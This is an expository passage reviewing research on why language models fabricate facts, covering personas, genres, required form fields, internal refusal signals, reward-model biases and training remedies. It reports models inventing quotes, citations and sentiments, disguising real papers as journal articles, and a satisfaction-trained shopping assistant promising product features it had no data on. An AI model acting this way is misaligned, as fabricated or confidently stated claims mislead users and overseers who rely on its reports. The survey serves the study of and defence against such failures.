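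Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) got more favourable results in *Principled Personas*, where expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. However, irrelevant details in the persona lowered performance, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That might help to explain why long personas did worse than short ones in the tests by Hu and colleagues, although those personas were meant to fit the task. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and Hu and colleagues found that models trained more heavily to follow system prompts lost more accuracy.

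The effect on stated confidence is more consistent. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, each model estimated how many of ten questions it could answer correctly. All three gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laypeople, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

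Models can be overconfident without any persona. When GPT-4o had to answer 100 short factual questions and state its confidence at the same time, its average confidence was 87%, but only 31 answers were correct. When it only had to estimate what share of the questions it could answer, it predicted 25% and then got 36% right. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result is a good reason not to treat an expert-sounding "certainly" as evidence that an answer is correct.

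Most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, so a model could pick a wrong option but couldn't add an invented award or date. They show whether a persona changes recall, but not whether it makes a model write longer biographies or invent more facts in them. The paired test with 50 notes could measure this if only one of the two prompts began with "You are an expert biographer."

### What each word is likely to change

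A request for a "confident" draft is most likely to change how certain the text sounds. It may turn "2016, I think" into "2016", as the news style often did in the experiment by Belem and colleagues, and it makes any invented award harder to spot. It is unclear whether it also leads models to invent more awards. "Do not hedge" is riskier because it could also stop a model from saying that information is missing, though none of the experiments described here tested that phrase alone. "Use direct sentences, but keep any doubt expressed in the note" is a way to request much the same tone while keeping qualifiers such as "I think".

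Asking for an "expert" tone has its clearest effect on how confident the model's answers sound, and its effect on accuracy is mixed. The word is also ambiguous in a biography. "Write as an expert biographer" describes the writer, but "present her as an expert" makes a claim about Pritchard that her note doesn't support. "Authoritative" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could describe the prose or the person.

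The evidence of harm is weakest for requests for a formal tone. Asking for complex language did not raise the error rate in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, though formal language need not be complex. Someone who asks for formal prose usually also asks for a particular document, such as a reference letter or a biography. A model is more likely to invent facts because readers expect them in that document than because the prose is formal.

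## Genres and forms that expect facts the writer does not have

A leadership biography usually mentions a degree, so a model may add one even when its source note doesn't mention one. Experiments show that some models will invent a fact to complete a form. Naming a genre may have the same effect, but this is less certain because none of the experiments described here gave a model the same note and changed only the genre.

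### How a genre could produce an invented degree

A language model learns from its training texts what each genre usually contains, such as the person's age in an obituary. Naming the genre in a prompt makes the model more likely to include those details. If it reaches the sentence about education without knowing the person's degree, it may well write one that such a person might have. It would then be relying on a genre prior, an expectation based on the kind of text rather than the facts of the case.

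Suppose that 90% of formal biographies mention a degree but only 20% of casual introductions do. A model that follows those rates without knowing Joan Pritchard's education will invent a degree for her at the same rates. If half of formal biographies also mention an award and 40% give a growth figure, and the model invents each detail independently, its formal biographies of her will contain 1.8 inventions on average, and only 3% will contain none.

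A model trained on finished biographies learns how often they mention a degree, which is the wrong rate to follow when it has no information about one. Human biographers mostly mention a degree because they know of one, and those who don't know of one can ask or leave it out. Finished biographies don't show what was in the writers' notes, so the model doesn't learn how rarely writers mention a degree when their notes contain none.

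Learning to leave out missing facts would counteract this. If the model dropped 95% of the degrees it would otherwise have invented, the rates would fall to 4.5% for formal biographies and 1% for casual introductions. The formal version would still invent degrees 4.5 times as often, but a test with 50 notes would probably not detect the difference.

### Training examples that go beyond their sources

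Some training data does include the writer's notes, but much of it teaches models to add facts that aren't in them. WikiBio, a dataset for training systems to write biographies from tables of facts, pairs 728,321 tables with the first sentence of the matching Wikipedia article, according to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021). *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) found that 62% of the Wikipedia texts include information that isn't in the table. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, warns that neural networks pick up such noise.

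The usual scoring methods added to the problem. BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an output matches the human-written text. A biography that used only facts from the table could lose points both for omitting the human writer's extra information and for including table facts that the writer had skipped. The 2019 study therefore proposed PARENT, a measure that compares the output with both the human-written text and the table.

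WikiBio covers only one genre, but a controlled experiment shows how training examples can set a model's default answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, the training answer was B half of the time and C the other half. On new questions, the less the model knew, the closer its answers came to the even split between B and C that it had learned from the unfamiliar training questions.

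In another test, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to reply that way when it lacked the answer. When they instead spread the same number of "I don't know" replies over random questions, the model's replies no longer depended on how familiar the question was. A model therefore has to learn to leave a detail out when it lacks the fact. If it only learned to skip education in some biographies, it would still invent degrees in the others.

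Kang and colleagues also trained the model to write biographies and plot summaries, with a scoring rule of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Adding a fact that has a probability *p* of being true changes the expected score by

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3,

which is positive only if *p* is above 60%. Guessing at a degree would rarely pay. In the best version, the share of true facts rose from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. For *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the model with ordinary training described a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The model with the new training wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

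### Forms with required fields

Forms are easier to test than genres because they list the facts they expect. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models social-media posts with the numbers of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose
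- a form in which every field allowed an escape value, an entry that says the information is missing
- a form with required fields and no escape value, which asked for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

The forms used JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read. Any specific claim about the reaction was an invention. The table gives the share of responses that contained one, with at least 40 trials for each figure:

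| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The format had the clearest effect on GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers but in all 40 forms with required fields. On one form, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

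With required fields, ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction in 100% of their answers, but for most of them this was only a small increase. The nine open-weight models already invented one in 91% of their prose answers on average.

The form with required fields has no valid entry for missing information, so a model can complete it only by inventing something. The 100% figures therefore show that most models will fill in the form even when they can't do so truthfully. A prompt that forbids a model from saying that information is missing puts it in a similar position.

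### Escape values and instructions not to infer

Adding escape values solved the problem for GPT-5.5, which used them in every trial, and Opus used them in most trials. Usman writes that all nine open-weight models ignored these values, but Gemma 4 26B invented facts less often on this form than in prose. The smaller Gemma 4 e4B invented them more often on the form, so a form can make a model more likely to invent facts even when it allows an honest answer.

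In a further test, software blocked any output that the form did not permit, so the models could not refuse in prose but could still enter escape values such as "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, five open-weight models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. Two of them used one for the level of controversy, 12 times in total. In a typical case, the model reported a positive mood, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody had written, and then entered "insufficient evidence" for the controversy. Those two models could produce the escape value, so a technical fault doesn't explain why they left it out of the other fields.

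An instruction not to infer sentiment worked much better in prose than on a form. In an earlier version of the task, it cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. On a form with required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. It stopped Phi-4 from inventing sentiment, though Phi-4 then returned a form full of empty values. Opus avoided inventing sentiment on the form with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, but the difference between prose and form is large. A company that relies on "do not invent anything" in a biography template could find that the instruction no longer works when it requests the same details as a form.

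### Fields that leave no room for doubt

The type of field also matters. Usman ran a second test with 20 customer-support tickets that had no transcript of the customer's call. On the form with required fields, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for all 20 customers from a fixed list, which left no room to write that the information was missing. It chose "frustrated" for one customer, apparently because the ticket had a high priority and the customer had called three times before. It invented complaints in three cases but no quotes, although the paper's abstract mentions invented customer quotes. In the quote field, it wrote that no quote was available.

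Some instructions for filling in forms even specify the false value. *SO-Bench* (2025) tests how well models extract data from images. Models are instructed to enter "#" characters when a required text field has no answer, and the first option when a field has a fixed list of options and no default. If a staff form listed "master's degree" first, a model following the second rule would give Joan Pritchard a master's degree, and a reader of her biography would not notice the error as they would a "#".

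The Claude models invented nothing about the customers. Haiku and Sonnet answered all 20 tickets with a prose refusal instead of the required fields, and Opus returned its own form with the status "insufficient_data". When the transcript was available, these three models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly.

Yet Sonnet had invented reactions in 90% of the forms about social-media posts. Usman suggests that models may be trained to treat inventing one person's words as worse than summarising a crowd. The ticket form also asked for a verbatim quote, which made the invention more obvious. Haiku likewise scored 0% for the posts because it refused all 40 forms. These refusals are honest, but software that expects a completed form will treat them as errors.

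### Is a genre an unwritten form?

A biography resembles a form with fields for education, career and honours, but treating it as one is an inference from Usman's results, not a finding. A writer can leave education out of a biography and still produce a good text, whereas software rejects a form if a required field is blank.

The prose results don't settle the matter either. GPT-5.5 almost always admitted in prose that it had no replies to go on, but it was answering a question about those replies. A request for a biography contains no question about Joan Pritchard's degree, and "Her education is unknown" would look odd on a company web page, so the model would have to leave her education out without comment. A direct test could give a model the same note with each of four requests: a list of facts, a plain paragraph, a leadership biography, and a form with a required "education" field.

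### Journal articles that do not exist

A model can also satisfy a strict request by changing facts that it can otherwise state correctly. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Researchers on these topics publish mostly at conferences, so the request was hard to satisfy. The form had fields for the journal, volume, number and pages, and the prompt ended with "All fields must be filled in."

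Both models did the task with reasoning, and with reasoning off or at its minimum. Twenty students then looked up the papers on Google Scholar. The table gives the share of the 250 records in each condition that had one of three problems:

| Problem | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
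| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| No such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

In one altered record, a paper from the NeurIPS conference appeared as an article in an IEEE journal, with a made-up volume and page range. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented paper because a search for the title finds a real paper by the same people.

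The figures only partly support Niimi's conclusion that reasoning replaces honest violations of the rule with distortions. For GPT-5.2, violations fell by about 62 percentage points, while altered and invented papers together rose by about nine. The remaining 53 points apparently became real journal articles, as the prompt required. With reasoning, the number of fully accurate records rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini.

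The invented papers look like probable values for an empty field. Of the 57 that the two models produced with reasoning, 25 were surveys. A title such as "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook" is easy to make up for almost any subject. But Niimi never removed the journal rule or the requirement to fill every field, so the experiment can't show how many errors either one caused.

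### No inventions in 5,760 answers

Eliav's result in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) seems to contradict all this. Five models answered questions about descriptions of fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, including some questions about facts that the text did not contain. Eliav presented the same descriptions as markdown, plain lines, prose or tables, in texts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. No model invented anything in 5,760 answers to questions about missing facts.

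Newer models can't be the whole explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in both experiments, and it invented a reaction in 55% of its prose answers in *PhantomFill*. Several differences in design could account for the gap:

- Eliav varied the format of the source, while *PhantomFill* varied the format of the answer. Eliav's models could always reply that the text didn't say, and they never had to complete a form.
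- Eliav's questions asked directly about the missing fact. A request for a biography leaves the model to notice the gap by itself.
- The fictional descriptions offered few clues to a missing fact. A post with 12,400 likes suggests a favourable reaction, and a job in logistics suggests a degree in business.

Eliav also counted every refusal as correct, and acknowledges that a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. On another set of questions, which contained false statements, Haiku's refusal rate rose from zero with the shortest texts to 90% at 128,000 tokens. Refusals could therefore explain part of the result for long texts, but they are a poor explanation for short ones, where most models rarely refused.

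### Invented citations, scenes and sources

Academic writing needs references, and a model that doesn't know any relevant ones may invent them. Llama 3.1 invented references even when it was only improving essays that already cited something.

A genre may create the need for a reference, but the model's knowledge of the field also affects whether the reference is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models invented 26.6% of references in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The study attributes the differences to training data, which contains far more freely available papers on AI than on structural engineering. The field also mattered more than the framing of the prompt, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.193 for field and 0.115 for framing.

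Legal writing has a similar need for precedents. Niimi warns that a model might present a lower court's ruling as a Supreme Court decision because the user wants a binding precedent. This is a prediction, since Niimi's experiment did not include legal texts.

Autobiographies need scenes, which the records of a person's life seldom describe in full. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared model-written autobiography with records of the person's life. The model included scenes that the records did not support in 96.7% of the days it described. This is the most direct evidence about a single genre, but without a plain chronology of the same days for comparison, the study cannot show how much of the invention came from the genre.

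News articles also require names, figures and sources, yet *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) found signs of factual errors or inventions in only about 3% of 983 generated articles. Most of these were details the reviewers could neither confirm nor refute, such as possibly fictional people or research. The two rates are not comparable, because checking each scene against a detailed record finds more unsupported claims than reading an article for suspicious facts. But the news result suggests that a genre can require many facts without most drafts containing an obvious invention.

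Storytelling might encourage invention in any genre, since a story needs details. *Confabulation* used software trained on Reddit posts to score how much conversational replies resembled stories, from 0 to 1. Replies with invented content scored higher on average than the others in all three datasets (0.620 vs. 0.518, 0.658 vs. 0.561, and 0.655 vs. 0.638). However, people wrote many of these replies, and the last difference is tiny. The direction of cause is also unclear. A request for a story may lead to invented details, but invented details also make a reply look more like a story, whatever prompted them.

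### How models register that a fact is missing

In a very small example published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2025), the company's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as ordinary text, and it filled the gap with a plausible answer, "Pickleball". When a user asked the same model in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers attribute the change to training for conversation. The wording of the two prompts also differs, and the unfinished sentence leaves room only for a sport.

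Some gaps may be easier to fill than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about made-up things, such as the country in which "Tedoso Hall" stands. One answer was the United States. The researchers suspected that models invent more readily when a simple rule connects a kind of name to a kind of answer. Using real examples, they fitted a rule of the form

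ô = Ws + b,

where s is the model's internal representation of the name and ô is the predicted representation of the answer. They then measured how much closer ô was to the true answer than s was. Across 15 kinds of fact, this improvement had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.84 with the rate of invention, depending on the model. The result is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect how few plausible answers some questions have. It does suggest testing each expected part of a biography separately, because a model might invent a home country more readily than the name of a former employer.

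Models also have internal signals that help them decline to answer. Anthropic's researchers identified features, patterns of internal activity that they can strengthen or weaken. In conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers strengthened these familiar-name features, the model named a random sport as Batkin's.

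Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2. When they strengthened the feature for unfamiliar names, the 2-billion-parameter version refused almost every question about the unknown people, films, cities and songs in a set of 100. The same model invented facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist when they strengthened the feature for familiar names.

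These signals can fail when a model has learned a name but not the requested fact. When the Anthropic researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, who is less famous. When the researchers weakened the features for familiar names enough, the model declined for Karpathy too. Similarly, a model could be more likely to invent an award for a fairly well-known executive than for Joan Pritchard. The researchers caution that they had to change the features far beyond their normal activity, so the features explain only part of the behaviour.

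A model's signal that information is missing can also be too weak to stop it from answering. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models just before the first word of a response. It measured the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer minus the score of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention, so a positive margin meant that the model favoured answering. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, which shows that the models had information about which questions they couldn't answer. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Earlier parts of the network raised the margin, and later parts often lowered it too little to reverse the preference for answering.

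The opening words of a reply have some influence on the rest of it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shifted the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B so that its replies began like refusals. Only about a third became refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the same opening words without changing the internal state produced refusals at the same rate. Kazei found no separate feature for confabulation, and confabulation looked like the model's ordinary attempt to answer with a fact missing.

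These experiments mostly examine the start of a reply to a question. Joan Pritchard's biography starts with her name and job, which are in the note, so the model has no reason to refuse there. Her degree, which the note leaves out, comes up several sentences later, in the middle of fluent prose. None of these experiments measured whether the model's signals for a missing fact are still strong enough at that point to make it leave the degree out.

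## What preference training rewards, and how to change it

Preference training may teach a model to invent a degree for Joan Pritchard. If raters prefer a complete biography to one with a visible gap, and seldom notice that the degree is made up, training will favour the invention. Experiments support parts of this explanation. Reward models give low scores to expressions of doubt, and a model trained for user satisfaction became four times as likely to promise product features it had no information about. But training can also reward guessing for reasons unrelated to smooth prose.

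### When inventing pays

Suppose a rater compares two drafts of Pritchard's biography. One gives her a master's degree, and the other has the placeholder "[education to be confirmed]". The rater doesn't have the note, so the degree looks like an ordinary fact and the placeholder looks like unfinished work.

A reward model gives each draft a score, *s*. Developers usually fit the scores so that the probability of raters choosing draft A over draft B is

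1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

If raters choose the draft with the degree 70% of the time, its score will be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Developers then train the language model to get higher scores, not to match the 70–30 split, so the model can end up including a degree almost every time even though only a moderate majority of raters preferred it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which raters slightly favoured longer answers and preference training greatly amplified that skew.

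The incentive depends on how often raters notice an invention. Suppose that filling a gap gains 1 point and a detected invention costs 5. If raters detect a share *d* of inventions, the average gain from inventing is

1 − 5d,

which is positive whenever detection is below 20%. Takano's reviewer, who had a list of the claims in each source, caught about 55% of the new ones. At that rate, inventing would lose 1.7 points on average. But in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2% of assertive texts and the researchers in 24.6%, which suggests a detection rate of roughly 9%. Inventing would then gain about half a point. The point values are made up, but with these numbers the same invention is a bad bet in front of a rater who has the source and a good one in front of a rater who doesn't.

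### Doubt costs more than certainty earns

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open-source reward model on questions about capital cities. They varied how the reply began. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with added certainty ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and replies with a hedge ("I think it's") −1.86.

They also examined the human choices behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. The raters disliked hedging but didn't favour added certainty. Their bias against hedging was much weaker than the reward model's. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, whereas under the formula above, the reward model's gap of 5.89 points implies that the plain reply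 would win more than 99% of the time.

This training would push "2016, I think" towards "2016" rather than "definitely 2016". Removing the hedge is enough to mislead people. When the same researchers asked people whether they would rely on an answer or look it up, they relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with added certainty.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by giving reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the answer was bad. The alternative here was an explicit statement of doubt, not a plain answer, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the low scores for "I'm certain".

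Newer reward models show the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one, since the hedge warns the reader, but all five favoured the unhedged answer. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

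### Length, jargon and vague praise

Reward models also respond to features that people may not value. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more like a list, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. They then compared four reward models' choices with the majority choice of three human raters, using 100 pairs of answers for each feature. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The models agreed with people most often about lists.

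Some of this bias can be traced to the training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, its raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models relied on such features more than people did. Across the five features, the average correlation with the reward models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human choices on the same rewritten answers.

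Rewarding jargon could make a model sound expert without making it invent anything. The result for length is harder to interpret, because lengthening an answer can add claims. In one printed example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise added a recommendation of "at least 30 minutes daily" and a reference to cortisol. A reward model that favours the longer version may be responding to the extra claims as well as the extra words.

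The bias towards vagueness would encourage a different kind of addition. The vague answers made many broad statements instead of a few specific ones. In Pritchard's biography, that would favour words like "respected" and "transformed" over an award with a name and a year. Both readers and raters will find the praise harder to disprove.

Preference training doesn't push every model towards longer and fuller answers, because some newer reward models don't favour length. Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models preferred correct solutions to school maths problems over wrong ones, using both short and long correct solutions. The oldest model did better when the correct solution was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove a bias towards length, did worse when it was long, and sometimes chose a concise wrong solution instead.

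### Promising features the assistant knows nothing about

These experiments compare scores for finished answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what a language model asserts before and after training for user satisfaction. The model acted as a shopping assistant. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant's data showed about that feature in the cheapest product. The table gives the share of replies from Llama 3 8B that claimed the product had it:

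| Assistant's data on the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row closely resembles the problem with Pritchard's degree. In both, someone wants a detail that the source doesn't mention and the reader can't check. After the training, the assistant supplied the detail in five out of six cases.

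Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They put the same question to the model in multiple-choice form and used the probability of its answer as a measure of internal belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

1 − |r|,

where *r* is the correlation between the belief and the claim the model makes to the customer. An index near 1 means that claims hardly depend on belief. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The model's estimates had not become much worse, but its claims followed them less closely.

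This experiment trained models for immediate satisfaction, and more than 80% of their replies earned the top rating. Developers of commercial models use a wider mix of goals. The trained models and the shopping scenarios also came from the same earlier project. Unverified claims, as identified by a judge model, rose by 55.6% in the shopping task, but by only 9.4% in a varied set of 2,400 scenarios and 4.2% on political questions. The smaller increases are less certain because human annotators often disagreed about which texts contained such claims.

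The experiment also does not show that smooth prose caused the high ratings. Customers may instead have liked hearing that the cheapest product had what they wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise saw a small loss of accuracy when they selected replies for persuasiveness, but persuasiveness is an effect on the reader that depends on more than style.

### Training for warmth

The best evidence that training in a style can itself cause errors comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from real conversations and rewrote the replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, without raters or a reward model.

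The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four sets of test questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.2 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The overall estimate was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

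Several checks suggest that warmth is the most likely cause. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 8B dropped 8.6 points on one of them. The warm replies were shorter, but an effect of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, which they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the test, these models' errors rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13.

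The cold result suggests that training a model to change its style need not make it less accurate. This matters for requests for formal prose, because a direct, neutral style is closer to a business register than a warm one is. Warmth also has a social aim. A sympathetic person may avoid contradicting someone who is upset, and the models may have learned that habit along with the wording.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the same two models with the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training on them. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, though the effects were generally weaker and less consistent than those of training. This is one of the few direct tests of a style instruction, but it measured wrong answers to questions, not unsupported additions to a source. *Nature* has since published the research, according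 to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

### Tests that give no credit for a gap

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for invented facts that doesn't depend on style. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, follow no pattern it could learn. A model that gives a date anyway will sometimes be wrong, however well it writes.

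Later training should stop the model from stating such guesses. But most popular tests mark each answer right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know" or for leaving out a doubtful detail. On these tests, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, instead of 0 for abstaining. The same guess would lose an average of 2.5 points under Kang and colleagues' scoring rule, which penalises false statements. Developers who choose models by right-or-wrong scores will favour the ones that guess.

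Checklists can have a similar effect when developers use them to score longer texts. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers tended to meet more of these criteria, but not more of those that required something to be absent. A checklist for leadership biographies could easily give points for mentioning education but none for avoiding invented qualifications.

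A preference for fluency and a scoring rule that rewards guessing could both be at work. To separate them, researchers could give raters or a reward model four versions of Pritchard's biography:

| | Smooth | Awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Degree invented | "She holds a master's degree in supply chain management." | "Degree: master's (supply chain)." |
| Degree left out | No mention of education | "[education to be confirmed]" |

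If fluency matters most, the two smooth versions should score well whether or not they mention a degree. If filling the gap matters most, the two versions that mention a degree should score well, including the clumsy one. Comparing an invention with a placeholder doesn't show which matters more, because the placeholder is both incomplete and awkward.

Existing results partly support each account. Ibrahim and colleagues raised error rates by changing the style of the example replies, without scoring any answers as right or wrong, so test scoring can't be the whole explanation. But some of the remedies below greatly reduce guessing by changing only the credit given for abstaining in training.

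### Does truth have no reward at all?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a stronger, philosophical argument, based on Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. DeVilling argues that because raters reward replies that seem helpful and fluent, preference training produces a system in which "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the scoring pushes it towards true statements. Confident invention would then result from the structure of the training rather than from a fault in it.

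The shopping experiment fits this description better than any other evidence here. Training weakened the link between the model's claims and what its data showed (Cramér's V fell from 0.575 to 0.269), but changed its internal estimates much less. The trained model still claimed a feature more often when the product had it.

Other results suggest that preference training does reward truth to some extent. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, ordinary preference training generally made models more accurate, although their stated confidence became less reliable. Raters can recognise many correct answers, and reward models learn some of that ability. Preference training also can't be the only source of invented facts, because the shopping assistant promised unknown features in 20.9% of cases even before preference training.

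DeVilling's examples are mostly anecdotes. One model gave the current time in Tokyo without access to a clock, and another wrote code for a library that doesn't exist. They illustrate the behaviour, but they can't show what caused it without the same models' answers from before preference training.

The argument is more convincing about the difference between a model's confidence and its wording. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly as "The answer is X", the reader has no warning about the other 15. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found that such a mismatch is common. When GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, the assertiveness of its explanations was only weakly related to its internal certainty.

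### Correcting the reward for confidence

Leng and colleagues tried two ways to stop rewarding confidence for its own sake. One trains the reward model on copies of good and bad answers with random confidence scores, so that it learns to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(c − 0.5)

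Here r₀ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from an answer that scores one point below.

Both methods brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy without making the models less accurate overall. On maths problems with Llama 3 8B, for example, the first method reduced calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73.

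However, neither method checks facts. The adjusted score treats an above-average reward as a sign that the answer is good. If the reward model overrates a polished biography that lists a false degree, the adjustment will increase the language model's reward for being confident in that answer.

Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty for hedging in all five of the trained reward models they tested. They found the average difference between a model's internal states for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then removed that component from the internal state before the model produced its score. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

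A related edit aimed at stated confidence was less reliable. In one reward model, it raised the correlation between favouring high confidence and being correct from 0.182 to 0.386. In another, the full-strength edit lowered the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. At half strength, the correlation in that model barely changed, at 0.353.

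### Rewarding accuracy and abstention

A more direct remedy is to reward true statements. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B 1 point for a short answer that was correct or openly uncertain, and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which are mostly about obscure facts. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

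By those figures, about 18% of all its answers were correct after training, compared with at most 22% before. Wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of the total to about 27%. The model lost a few correct answers but avoided many false ones. That is probably a good trade for a company biography, but someone who wants quick suggestions to check might disagree.

The scoring rule gave "I don't know" as much reward as a correct answer, so the model could never score lower by abstaining than by answering. It still attempted nearly half of the questions, presumably because of other parts of its training. Developers can adjust the size of the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

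### Training on better comparisons

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the preference data instead. They had GPT-4o add jargon, vagueness or another unwanted feature to answers that raters had rejected, then trained the reward models to score the answer the raters had chosen above the altered one. The models' disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, and by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. Their general performance hardly changed.

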